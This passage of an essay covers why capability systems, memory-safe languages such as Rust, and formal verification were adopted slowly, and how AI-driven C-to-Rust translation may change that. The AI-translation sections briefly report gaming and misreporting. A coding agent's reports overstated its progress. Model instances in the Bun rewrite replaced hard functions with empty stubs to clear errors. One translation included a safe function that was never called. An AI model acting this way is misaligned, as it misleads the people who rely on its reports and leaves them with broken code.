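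A recent experiment supports Colwell's point about the compiler. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) describes a hobbyist who built a computer around a real 432 and wrote the test code by hand. The article reports that an 8086 took 2.5 times as long as the 432 to calculate 2,048 digits of pi. But the computer scientist David Chisnall, in a Lobsters discussion of the article, suspects that the test is misleading because calculating pi is nearly all arithmetic. It makes little use of the memory management that made the 432 unusual. The result shows that the 432 could do arithmetic quickly, but it doesn't change Colwell's figures for how much capabilities slowed it down.

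### Weighing the explanations

Slow hardware explains the early failures well. Hydra's domain switches were too slow to use as its designers intended, and Intel's 432 lost to the company's own cheaper chip. The problem outlasted these machines. Bershad, Anderson and colleagues found in *Lightweight Remote Procedure Call* that designers of later small-kernel systems merged loosely related parts into one protection domain because messages between domains were too slow.

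Yet speed was not a permanent obstacle. Levy argued in *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* that, with caches, capability lookups were probably no slower in principle than ordinary virtual memory, which also relies on several levels of tables. They did make the hardware more complex, which left more room for error in it. If he was right, something other than speed must have prevented the adoption of capability systems once computers became fast.

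Existing software is the most likely reason. Unix programs are written to open any file by name and to run with all of their user's rights. A capability system can run them inside a compatibility layer that holds tokens for all the user's files and looks up names on request, but this brings back ambient authority and the confused deputy problem. Compatibility therefore removes part of the safety advantage that was supposed to attract users, whereas B, in the last section's invented example, could become more compatible without becoming less safe.

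When the 432 went on sale in 1981, Microsoft had not yet released Windows, so lock-in to Windows can't explain why the 432 failed. The order of events suggests that capability systems were too slow and incomplete while the market was still open, and that by the time hardware had caught up, the programs people used were already written for Unix and Windows.

Incompleteness may have held capability systems back as much as slowness did. Butler Lampson and Howard Sturgis wrote of CAL that they had failed to see that "a kernel is not the same thing as an operating system". They had badly underestimated the work needed to make the kernel usable by ordinary programmers, and they thought Hydra's developers had repeated the mistake. IBM, by contrast, sold the System/38 with compilers, a database and the languages its customers already used. The machine's success is good evidence that capabilities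 could sell as part of a finished product, though it doesn't show that customers bought it for its capabilities.

Managing the tokens is also a burden. A linker, which joins pieces of compiled code into one program, may need thousands of files that another program created a moment ago. Giving it one token for the whole directory avoids handling a token for each file, but grants more access than it needs. An administrator can see who can read a file by checking its access list, but in a capability system that information is scattered across the tables of many programs.

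Miller and colleagues reply that access lists have a bookkeeping problem of their own. A list must name each user or program that may have access, but programs start and stop too often to be listed individually. Systems therefore list people, and every program a person runs gets the same rights. Capability systems avoid this because programs create and pass tokens as they work. Both sides have a point, because tokens suit programs while lists suit the administrator responsible for those programs.

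Miller and colleagues also blame three mistaken beliefs: that capabilities and access lists are equivalent, that capability systems cannot confine programs, and that nobody can take back access once it is granted. The first comes from a grid often used in teaching, with users down the side and files along the top. An access list is one column of the grid and a list of capabilities is one row, so they seem to hold the same information. But the grid doesn't show how rights change over time, or whether a program must choose which of its rights to use. The third belief is wrong because access granted through a forwarder can be taken back.

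These errors seem to have mattered more to researchers than to the market. Miller and colleagues quote papers from 1984 to 2001 and say people cited the second and third beliefs as reasons to avoid capabilities. But by 1984 Hydra was gone and the 432 had failed to sell, so the myths can hardly have caused those first failures, though they may have discouraged people from trying again.

Most capability systems also had only one backer. Hydra depended on one university's hardware, CAP on another's, and the 432 on Intel's continued support. When the backer lost interest, no other supplier could carry on the work, whereas Unix ran on machines from many companies. The System/38 also had only one backer, but it survived because IBM had paying customers and a reason to continue.

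### Who controls the spread of rights?

The belief about confinement comes from a real technical dispute. Military systems sort information into levels of secrecy, and a program cleared for secret data must not write to a less secret file, because it could leak that data. In 1984, Earl Boebert described a way around this rule. A low-level program has a token that lets it write to a low-level memory area, and it stores a copy of the token there. A high-level program is allowed to read low-level data, so it can read the token and use it to write secret data to that area.

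Miller and colleagues answer that the attack works only if a program can move capabilities wherever it can move data. Nearly all capability systems keep the two separate. The kernel can block the attack by letting the high-level program read data from the low-level area but not take capabilities from it.

*Capability-Based Systems* (Smalley, 1999), part of a paper on the Flask security architecture, makes the broader criticism that in a capability system, whoever has a token largely decides who gets it next. An organisation with a central security policy needs that decision to follow the policy. Hydra and KeyKOS added ways to limit the spread of tokens, but the Flask paper argues that each system still mostly supported only the policies its designers had in mind, and that the additions made it so complex that capabilities lost much of their appeal.

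The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Miller and colleagues show that a capability system can enforce a particular strict rule. Flask's designers wanted administrators to be able to change the rules without rebuilding the system, so their prototype checked each use or transfer of a capability against a separate policy. In this design, capabilities limit what each program can reach, and the policy controls who may have them.

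This criticism does little to explain Unix's success, because ordinary Unix also served central policies badly by letting the owner of a file decide who could read it. The criticism would have mattered most to military buyers, the intended customers for Digital's VAX security kernel. Flask's ideas later entered Linux as an optional layer called SELinux, another case of a dominant system adding what it lacked.

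### What the incumbents absorbed

Unix had something close to capabilities almost from the start. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks the user's rights once and returns a file descriptor, a small number that refers to an entry in the program's own table. The program then reads and writes through the descriptor, and can send it to another program. Miller and colleagues consider descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. One difference is that an access list controls the channel through which programs send descriptors. The larger one is that a Unix program can always open more files by name.

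Capsicum, the capability mode in FreeBSD, closes that gap for programs that enter it. A compressor can open its input and output files in the usual way and then enter capability mode. After that, the kernel refuses requests to open files by their global names, and the program has only the descriptors it already holds. It can restrict each of these further, for example to reading. Programs that never enter the mode run as before. This makes Capsicum easy to adopt one program at a time, but it protects only programs whose developers have adapted them to use it.

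Phones are a more doubtful case, even though Luu changed his verdict on capabilities to "yes" because of them. Permission to use the camera or read the contacts belongs to the whole app, and any part of the app can use it. This is still ambient authority, but over a shorter list of rights. Miller and colleagues made a similar complaint about "POSIX capabilities", a Unix feature that divides the administrator's power into a fixed set of broad rights and shares little with real capabilities except the name. A phone's file picker is closer to a real capability system, because choosing a photo to send can itself give the app access to that photo and no others.

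WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that runs in browsers and on servers, let designers start over with a new system interface. A WebAssembly program can't call the operating system directly. Its standard system interface, WASI, lets it reach files only through directories that the host has opened for it in advance. Existing C programs still expect to open files by name, so a support library takes the name and searches the permitted directories for a match. This compatibility does little to weaken safety, because the search can't go beyond what the host has granted.

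Google's Fuchsia is the most ambitious recent attempt to build a general-purpose operating system this way. Its kernel, Zircon, is not based on Linux. Programs use objects through handles, much like the capabilities described above, and a new program starts with only the handles that others give it. Google has installed Fuchsia on its Nest Hub smart displays, where few users had old programs they needed to keep using. Android phones still run on Linux, and Fuchsia's developers have built a layer for running Linux programs on Fuchsia.

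## Why did memory-safe languages take decades to enter systems software?

Programmers knew how to stop an out-of-bounds write long before C existed. Tony Hoare designed a compiler for the language ALGOL 60, which Elliott Brothers, a small British computer maker, delivered in 1963. Programs it compiled checked every array index against the array's bounds as they ran. Many years later, the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch the checks off to make finished programs faster. Hoare (1980) recalls in *The Emperor's Old Clothes* that they unanimously said no, because they knew how often such errors happened in production and how much harm one could do.

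Unlike the software buyers in Anderson's account, who can't tell what they are getting, these customers ran the programs themselves and suffered from the mistakes. But they didn't welcome every precaution, and wanted ALGOL to drop its rule that programmers must declare each variable. Hoare took the request to the language's committee, which refused. The array checks took some machine time and caught errors the customers had already met, whereas declarations made more work for programmers.

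In 1980 Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users still hadn't learned that programs should check array bounds. C, which was then spreading with Unix, had no such checks.

### Why C kept systems work

Systems software includes operating systems, device drivers, browsers and other programs that control the machine directly or need most of its speed. Bell Labs developed C in the early 1970s and soon rewrote Unix in it. Universities and companies that adopted Unix also got a C compiler, and their programs used the kernel's services by calling C functions.

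C also suited systems programming. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (Sartakov, 2026) points out that C's constructs correspond closely to machine operations, so a programmer can predict what machine resources a line of code will use. A C program needs very little supporting software while it runs.

Array bounds checks alone would probably not have kept safer languages out, since each check is a single comparison that compilers can often remove. It is harder to manage memory that a program requests while it runs and must later give back. In C, the programmer decides when to free this memory. Freeing it too late wastes memory, while freeing it too early causes a use-after-free bug, in which the program keeps using memory that may now hold something else, perhaps something an attacker chose.

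For decades, memory-safe languages usually relied on garbage collection, which frees unused memory automatically. A collector needs extra memory and may pause the program at moments the programmer didn't choose. A pause of a tenth of a second is harmless in a payroll program, but it can make a driver respond too late to a device that needs an answer within microseconds. Ada, which the US military required for a time, checked array bounds without a collector, but a program that freed memory by hand could still free it too early.

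A few groups did build operating systems in garbage-collected languages, including the makers of the Lisp machines and, later, Microsoft's researchers with Singularity, so the obstacle wasn't absolute. Still, systems programmers who rejected the safe languages of 1990 often had sound technical reasons, which are enough to explain their choice without lock-in.

### Java's success in business software

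Memory-safe languages displaced older ones in software where pauses for garbage collection didn't matter. Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995, with array bounds checks, garbage collection and no way to calculate a memory address by hand. Within about a decade, Java and Microsoft's similar language C# had replaced C++ and COBOL as the usual choice for new business software.

Java offered buyers more than safety. Programmers no longer had to track every piece of memory, which saved them work and reduced crashes. A compiled Java program could run on any machine that had a Java virtual machine, the software that executes it. Java came with a large library for networking and other common tasks, and Sun gave the basic tools away. Its syntax was similar enough to C++ that programmers could keep many of their habits.

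Timing helped Java too, because companies were starting to build software for the web and much of that work had no old code to protect. Business programs also spend much of their time waiting for databases and networks, which hid Java's slower speed.

It is hard to say how much memory safety contributed to Java's success, so that success is weak evidence that buyers will pay for safety. But it is good evidence that they will accept safety as part of a product they want for other reasons, as they did with virtual memory.

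### How programmers choose a language

The largest study of the question, Leo Meyerovich and Ariel Rabkin's *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption* (2013), supports the same conclusion. It combined records of more than 200,000 projects on SourceForge, a site that hosted open-source software, with several surveys of between about 1,000 and 13,000 programmers each. The project records showed which languages people used, and the surveys covered their reasons.

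Programmers said that the strongest influences on their choice of language were open-source libraries, existing code, and their own or their team's experience. Properties of the language itself, such as performance and reliability, mattered less. When they compared the languages themselves, they valued being able to express ideas easily more than help in writing correct code.

These are volunteers' accounts of their own decisions, and someone who picks a language for its libraries may not notice that the libraries exist because the language was fast. But the answers fit the theory of increasing returns well. They also suggest that a safe language for systems work would need to match C's speed and be able to use existing C libraries from the start.

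### Ownership and borrowing

Rust, which reached version 1.0 in 2015 after years of development at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, meets both conditions. Its compiler works out when each piece of memory is no longer needed, so the program doesn't need a garbage collector. A four-line example shows how:

```
let name = String::from("Mary");
let label = &name;
drop(name);
println!("{label}");
```

The first line puts a piece of text in memory and makes `name` its owner. Every value in Rust has exactly one owner, and the compiler adds code to free the value when its owner goes out of scope. The second line lets `label` borrow the text, so `label` can read it but doesn't own it. The third line frees the text early, and the fourth tries to print it through `label`.

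The equivalent C program compiles, and it may print "Mary" if nothing else has reused the memory. The Rust compiler rejects the third line because the program uses `label` afterwards. If the programmer deletes the last line, the borrow ends sooner and the program compiles.

Rust also lets a value have any number of read-only borrows, or a single borrow that can change it, but never both at once. This matters because changing a value can move it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists a bug of this kind in Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Bun kept pointers into a table of network streams. A user's JavaScript could run during an operation and make the table reorganise, and Bun then followed the old pointers into memory it no longer owned. Safe Rust doesn't let a program hold ordinary references into a table while something else changes it.

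The compiler makes all ownership checks before the program runs, so they add no run-time overhead. But Sartakov notes that programmers must learn new concepts and may take longer to write a first version. Some common structures, such as lists whose items point both forwards and backwards, also fit badly with single ownership.

That is one reason Rust has "unsafe" blocks. Inside them, a programmer can follow unchecked pointers and call functions written in C, although most of Rust's other checks still apply. Programmers usually put a small unsafe block inside a function that other code can call safely, so reviewers know where to look.

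Unsafe blocks also make Rust practical to use alongside old code. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) lists direct calls to and from C among Rust's main attractions, along with comparable speed and the lack of a garbage collector. A team can replace one component and leave the rest as it is. In terms of the invented example with designs A and B, Rust could use most of its rival's ecosystem without giving up much of its safety advantage, which capability systems had been unable to do.

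### Android's results

Google's Android team has published the most detailed record of what happens next. Memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's reported vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. According to Vander Stoep, the share stayed above the usual industry figure of 70% for the first three years and has been below it since. In 2025, Google's own developers added slightly more Rust than C++ to the platform, net of deletions.

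Android now contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which the team has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, roughly 5,000 times as high, so Vander Stoep's claim of a more than thousandfold reduction appears conservative.

A rate calculated from one event is very uncertain. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as 1.1 per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. A bigger problem is that people have been searching the C and C++ code for much longer. The newer Rust code must contain some undiscovered flaws, though it would take thousands to close the gap.

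The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes images. Unsafe code in it could write past the end of a buffer, the same kind of error as in the three lines of C. Rust's safer design didn't prevent the overflow, but hardening added as a retrofit stopped it from silently changing other data. Android's memory allocator had placed forbidden pages around the buffer, so the overflow caused a crash instead. The crash helped engineers find the bug, although the reports slowed them down by not making clear that an overflow was the cause. They fixed it before any public release.

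About 4% of Android's Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep takes the single near-miss as evidence that unsafe Rust is much safer than C, perhaps because the blocks are small and reviewers give them extra attention.

Rust's effect on development surprised the team more than its effect on safety. Engineers "roll back", or undo, a merged change when it causes trouble, and they rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent 25% less time in review. Managers can notice a drop in rollbacks more easily than the absence of a vulnerability. If these gains are real, Rust has some of Java's appeal.

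Google's comparison can't establish that Rust caused the differences, because nobody assigned the work at random. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, counted only Android's own developers, many of whom use both languages, and checked that the differences lasted for several years. But teams may have chosen Rust for fresh, self-contained components, while C++ changes more often touched old code that few people understood, which would go wrong more often in any language. The engineers who first adopted Rust may also have been unusually careful or keen. Google has promoted Rust for years, and a company with worse results might not have published them.

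A better test would give similar new components to randomly chosen teams. I expect the productivity gains would shrink more than the safety gains, because the compiler rejects use-after-free bugs in safe code no matter who wrote it.

### Why the old code can wait

Memory-safety flaws fell as a share of Android's vulnerabilities even though Google left most of the old C and C++ in place. This was possible because people find and fix flaws over time, so code that has been in use for years usually has fewer left per line than new code.

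Suppose a program written in C has 1,000 memory-safety flaws, and its developers find and remove half of the remaining ones every two years. Over the same two years they write new C containing 500 more. The total never changes. If they write the new code in Rust and add almost no such flaws, the total halves every two years:

| Years | Flaws if new code is in C | Flaws if new code is in Rust |
|---|---|---|
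| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 125 |

After six years, 87.5% of the flaws are gone without anyone rewriting existing code. The middle column may also help explain why the industry's rate of such vulnerabilities stayed flat for two decades despite so much testing: developers were adding flaws about as fast as they removed them.

By the same numbers, rewriting old code first is usually a poor use of money. Flaws per line halve five times in ten years, so ten-year-old code has one thirty-second as many as new code. A team would have to rewrite 32 lines of it to avoid as many flaws as it would by writing one new line in Rust.

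The calculation assumes that people keep examining the code, because code that no one examines doesn't become safer with age. A parser that reads untrusted files may also be worth rewriting however old it is. Google has replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with memory-safe ones.

### The dispute over Rust in Linux

Linux, the kernel under Android and most servers, shows what can go wrong when different people maintain the new and old code. Its developers accepted experimental support for Rust in 2022, when almost all of the kernel was in C. Each maintainer controls a part of the kernel, and they often change the interfaces between parts. Changing a C interface can break Rust code that depends on it. Some maintainers feared they would have to learn Rust and repair that code themselves, or lose the freedom to change their own.

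The argument peaked in early 2025, when Christoph Hellwig, a senior maintainer, objected to Rust code that used the kernel's interface for giving devices direct access to memory. He said a second language would make the kernel too hard to maintain. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, answered that maintainers could ignore Rust but couldn't veto Rust code merely because it used their interfaces. By then, several Rust developers had resigned from their roles, worn out by the conflict.

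Hellwig's worry was reasonable, because compatibility takes work, and in Linux some of that work can fall to people who gain little from it. Google can settle such a dispute in its own code by instructing its employees, but Torvalds has no such authority over Linux developers, who work for many companies or for none.

In December 2025, the Linux kernel's leading developers agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment. Rust enters 2026 as a permanent second language, used mainly for new drivers, while the kernel is still overwhelmingly written in C. Android has its first production Rust driver, in its version of Linux 6.12, and Vander Stoep reports work with the companies Arm and Collabora on another for graphics chips. So far, Linux has absorbed part of the safer design and kept its position.

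### When a machine does the rewriting

*Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) explains that so much old code remains because rewriting it takes more human effort than the benefit justifies. AI could change this by reducing the effort of switching, even if Rust itself doesn't improve.

Automatic translators from C to Rust existed before language models. C2Rust, the best known, converts a program piece by piece and keeps every unchecked pointer. Sartakov describes its output as essentially C code in Rust syntax, with no added safety. To do better, a translator must infer what the programmer intended, because the C program doesn't contain information such as how long an array is or which part of the program should free a piece of memory.

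Language models can often translate C into mostly safe Rust. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that directs AI coding agents and checks their work. It was given 24 C programs, most of them longer than 1,000 lines, and its translations passed the tests for 22. On average, about 0.1% of the lines in its translations were unsafe, compared with 69.6% for C2Rust. An ordinary coding agent without this supervision did worse than its reports suggested. Its code compiled and passed the tests it had, but it had translated only 64.4% of the functions and 3% of the test cases.

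DARPA, the US military's research agency, is testing whether such tools can work at scale. Its TRACTOR programme aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer, according to *Translating All C to Rust*. Six teams began work in June 2025. Farrukh and colleagues report that the teams passed an average of 82.2% of the first set of tests, with results ranging from 48% to 98.7%.

Those scores don't yet provide much evidence about the hardest bugs. Okhravi and colleagues, who designed the tests, explain that the first set excluded programs that request memory as they run. The remaining programs never free memory, so they can't have the bug of using memory after it is freed, which Rust's ownership rules were meant to prevent. The second set includes programs that request memory as they run, and it comes with a modified version of libgit2, a library of about 100,000 lines.

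The designers also found a translation that contained a safe Rust function and an unsafe one that did the same work, but the program never called the safe one.

In his talk *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, TRACTOR's manager, Wallach (2026), says it is too early to tell which approach is winning. He considers translating a program easier than showing that the new version does what the old one did, because many old programs have poor tests and no specification except their own code.

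The evidence supports him. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) runs the published output of eleven AI translators and the original C on newly generated inputs and compares the results. All eleven had released faulty translations, with 160 defects in total, 93 of them plain errors on ordinary inputs. In one, the command `tail -c 3` printed the last three lines of a file instead of the last three bytes.

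The translators' own checks had approved 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of these, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault. Hassnain tested his own tests by planting bugs, and they caught between 20% and 91%, depending on the translator, so he probably missed some defects. Some of these tools are research prototypes built on models now well out of date, but using a better model wouldn't fix a test that can't detect the error.

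Translated code must produce correct output, but it must also be fast and reliable. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compared automated and human translations of the standard GNU command-line tools. Newer automated techniques removed some unsafe patterns, but they often made the code slower or introduced problems with parallel threads or new ways to crash.

### Bun's eleven days

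Bun was a much larger job, with much better tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a low-level language in which programmers free memory by hand, and he was tired of fixing the same kinds of memory bug. In May 2026 he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to rewrite 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral source.

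Sumner first spent about three hours with the model working out rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, two others received only the code and looked for mistakes. An early attempt to compile everything produced about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. When some began replacing difficult functions with empty ones to remove the errors, he changed the reviewers' instructions.

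Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the new version. They make more than a million checks. Sumner merged the new code once it passed them all.

At Anthropic's list prices, the work cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line, not counting Sumner's time or the cost of the tests. He estimates that doing the job by hand would take three engineers a year, or about $1.70 a line if an engineer costs $300,000 a year. The AI's cost advantage is therefore far smaller than the factor of some 3,000 implied by the industry estimate of a trillion dollars for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line.

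By Sumner's figures, the AI cut the cost of the rewrite about fivefold and the time more than thirtyfold. The time saved probably mattered more, because his team could not have stopped fixing bugs and adding features for a year. He says they would never have done the rewrite by hand.

The new version brought back the array checks that Hoare's customers had insisted on. On Mac and Linux, Bun's Zig code had run with those checks switched off for speed. A mistake in the translation exposed an old off-by-one error, and the program halted where the Zig version would have written past the end of an array. Even with the checks on, the new version was 2 to 5% faster than the Zig version in Sumner's benchmarks.

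He also reports 19 known regressions (things the move broke), all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. About 4% of the new code is unsafe, and much of that is calls to C and C++ libraries. During the rewrite, the model wrote code that gave memory to a C library and then freed that memory while the library was still using it. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library will do later, but one of the AI reviewers caught the error.

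### Are languages still a form of lock-in?

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, was glad to see Bun leave the language but unconvinced by Sumner's reasons. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he argues that teams get rid of bugs mainly by putting engineering time into finding them, as the developers of TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, did. He adds that some of the improvements Sumner credits to the new version, including its smaller size, came from work that Bun's team could have done in Zig.

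He also argues that if the tests missed so many bugs in the Zig version, passing them is weak evidence that a million lines of Rust that no person had fully reviewed are correct. This objection is strong for wrong behaviour in general, and the 19 regressions support it. It is weaker for memory errors, because the compiler rules those out in safe Rust whether or not a test covers them.

Spending the same money and the same model's effort on repairing the Zig code would settle Kelley's first point, but nobody has tried it. Until someone does, Bun's case shows that moving to a safer language has become cheap for some projects, but not that moving was the best use of the money.

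It is also uncertain how many projects could follow Bun's example. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely says Bun had a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing the outcome. The old C programs that worry Wallach tend to lack such tests, and often the engineer who knew the code has left.

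Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, argues more broadly that programming languages used to lock projects in but increasingly don't, since Bun could probably move to almost any language in a week or two (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the invented example, A's users stayed because a switching cost of 2 outweighed B's lead of 1. If AI brings that cost close to zero, existing users should choose B, as new users would.

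Hashimoto adds that this makes Rust expendable too. If a safer language gains users because switching is easy, it can lose them the same way to a less safe language that is faster or more convenient. Translation also changes only the code a team controls. Bun still runs on JavaScriptCore, the C++ engine in Apple's Safari browser, and a memory error there can undo the safety guarantees of the Rust code around it.

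## Why has formal verification stayed rare, and is AI changing that?

Rust rules out the same few kinds of error in every program, but a formal proof can rule out any failure that someone can state precisely, including a wrong answer. Computer scientists worked out how to prove programs correct in the 1960s, yet very little of the software in daily use comes with a proof.

### A proof about three lines of C

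```
int midpoint(int low, int high) {
    return (low + high) / 2;
}
```

Programs that search a sorted list use a function like this to find the midpoint between two positions. A specification might require the result to lie between `low` and `high` whenever 0 ≤ `low` ≤ `high`.

The proof is short. Since `low` is no greater than `high`, their sum is at least twice `low` and at most twice `high`, so half the sum lies between them. C drops any fraction when it divides, but `low` is a whole number, so dropping the fraction can't take the result below `low`.

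The function can still fail. The proof treats the inputs as whole numbers with no upper limit, while an `int` in C usually stops at 2,147,483,647. If `low` is 1.5 billion and `high` is 2 billion, the sum doesn't fit. On a typical machine it wraps to a negative number, and the function returns −397,483,648. In the 1980s, Jon Bentley published a proof of a search program that had this flaw. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had contained the same bug for about nine years.

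A tool with an accurate model of C's arithmetic would have rejected the proof. It would accept one for `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never exceeds `high`. The specification is also weak, because a function that always returned `low` would satisfy it, even though a search using that function might never finish. Even with a good specification, users must still trust things such as the compiler and the processor.

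For larger programs, people write proofs in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). Each contains a small checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The checker would catch a slip in the algebra above, but it can't detect a specification that is too weak or a model of arithmetic that doesn't match the machine.

### Proofs that nobody reads

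In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" that formal verification was bound to fail. In their view, a written proof alone doesn't convince mathematicians that a theorem is true. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. They thought proofs about programs never get this scrutiny because they are long and dull, and nobody else has a use for them.

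They also objected that the specification of a real system would be about as long and intricate as the system itself, and that a proof would soon be out of date because programs change so often.

Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, dismissed an early version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, however many people believe it. A more practical answer is that a machine can check the proofs, so people need to scrutinise only the specification and the checker, which many proofs share.

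The philosopher James Fetzer made a different criticism in 1988. He argued that a proof is about an abstract program, but programs run on physical machines, and nobody can prove how a physical object will behave. The midpoint function is a practical example, since its proof was sound but relied on a wrong model of the machine.

### Half a day for every line

The operating-system kernel seL4 was the first large test of these objections. By 2009, its developers had proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires on every input. The proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years, while building the kernel itself took roughly two. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of C. At $300,000 a year for an engineer, that is about $690 a line, compared with about $1.70 to rewrite a line of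 Bun by hand.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the barriers to verification, reports the seL4 developers' estimate that a second attempt would take less effort, 8 person-years. But it also cites evidence that effort grows with the square of a program's length. Linux, at 40 million lines, is about 4,000 times as long as seL4. At that rate, verifying it would take 16 million times the effort, or about 128 million person-years.

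The evidence for this rule is thin and comes largely from seL4, but the rule is plausible because a new feature can break properties that the rest of the code depends on. If it holds, verifying ten independent 10,000-line programs takes a tenth of the effort of verifying one 100,000-line program, which is a strong reason to verify small parts separately.

Kleppmann argues that formal verification is rare because, for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving there are none. He adds that users bear much of the cost of bugs. These two reasons are probably enough to explain why verification stayed rare, even without an entrenched rival like the one that kept capability systems out.

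### How well do the proofs hold up?

CompCert, a C compiler created by Xavier Leroy, comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it at 42,000 lines of Rocq and 3 person-years of work. The essay on cyber resilience gives a figure of 6 person-years, perhaps for a later version.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, and if the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 300 previously unknown bugs in mainstream compilers. In CompCert they found a few errors in parts that the proof didn't cover, but none in the verified optimisation stages, where other compilers had many.

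Few people have read CompCert's proof closely, but years of computer time spent looking for mistakes in the code it covers found none. This result is a good answer to the 1979 argument about readers.

Verified systems can still fail because of bugs outside the parts that were verified. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate to store data or agree on a result. They found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the protocols to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one system, the restart code treated any failure to open a saved file as if the file didn't exist, so a server that was short of memory could restart without its data.

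Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the bugs were in the places that Fetzer's criticism and the complaint about specifications would suggest.

### Small parts inside large products

CompCert remains a niche compiler. According to the essay on cyber resilience, it has a few safety-critical users, and the code it produces can run more slowly because nobody has verified the aggressive optimisations that other compilers use.

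Verified cryptography has been adopted much more widely. Firefox includes routines from HACL*, a verified library, and Chrome uses arithmetic code from a similar project called Fiat Cryptography. These routines suit verification unusually well because they are short, seldom change, and compute things mathematicians have already defined. An error in one can also expose everything a user sends.

Browser makers could replace these routines one at a time without changing the code that called them. The developers of miTLS spent ten years on a verified version of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Its programming interface differs from that of OpenSSL, the unverified library that most applications use, so developers would have to rewrite those applications to switch. Few people adopted it. The projects also differ in size, since a whole protocol is much larger than a single routine, but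 the contrast fits the earlier example in which a safer design wins by using its rival's ecosystem.

### A helicopter, changed one part at a time

DARPA tried the same approach on whole vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Researchers had recently shown that they could take over a car remotely, including its brakes, through its wireless connections. Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, wanted to test whether formal methods could protect military vehicles from such attacks. Several teams built the new software, and a separate "red team" attacked the vehicles before and after the changes.

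The first aircraft was a small quadcopter, and the red team easily took control of the original version. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, then wrote a new autopilot in Ivory, a language that compiles to C and prevents the usual memory errors. Other researchers modelled which components could send messages to which, and used the model to check properties of the whole design. Even with the new source code, the red team couldn't take control of the new version.

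The second aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. It already had a great deal of working software, far too much to verify. The engineers concentrated on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and manages equipment such as the camera. They changed it in three stages:

1. They installed seL4 on the computer and ran the existing Linux system on top of it in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer.
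2. They divided the Linux system among several virtual machines, so that untrusted software such as the camera's had one to itself. seL4 allowed only the communication between them that the design required.
3. They moved the most critical functions out of Linux and ran them directly on seL4.

The first stage added little protection, but the helicopter still worked, and the engineers could test each later change against that version.

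In 2015 the red team had six weeks to attack the helicopter and began with full control of the virtual machine that ran the camera software. They could crash that virtual machine, but they couldn't use it to reach the rest of the aircraft. In a later demonstration, the helicopter withstood an attack in flight.

Most of the code on the Little Bird helicopter was still unverified when HACMS ended. The programme had mainly improved confinement, by putting a verified kernel, seL4, between parts that might contain bugs. Unlike the earlier capability systems, seL4 could run old software without losing much of its protection. Each Linux system on the helicopter kept its own weaknesses, but seL4 controlled what could pass between them.

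Cost was less of an obstacle for the helicopter because seL4's developers had already done the 20 person-years of work. But HACMS was a publicly funded demonstration. A manufacturer would have had to pay for the redesign and new certification, even though aviation's rules accept formal proofs as evidence. A red team's failure over six weeks is also much weaker evidence than a proof, particularly for the unverified parts.

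### The case that AI changes the price

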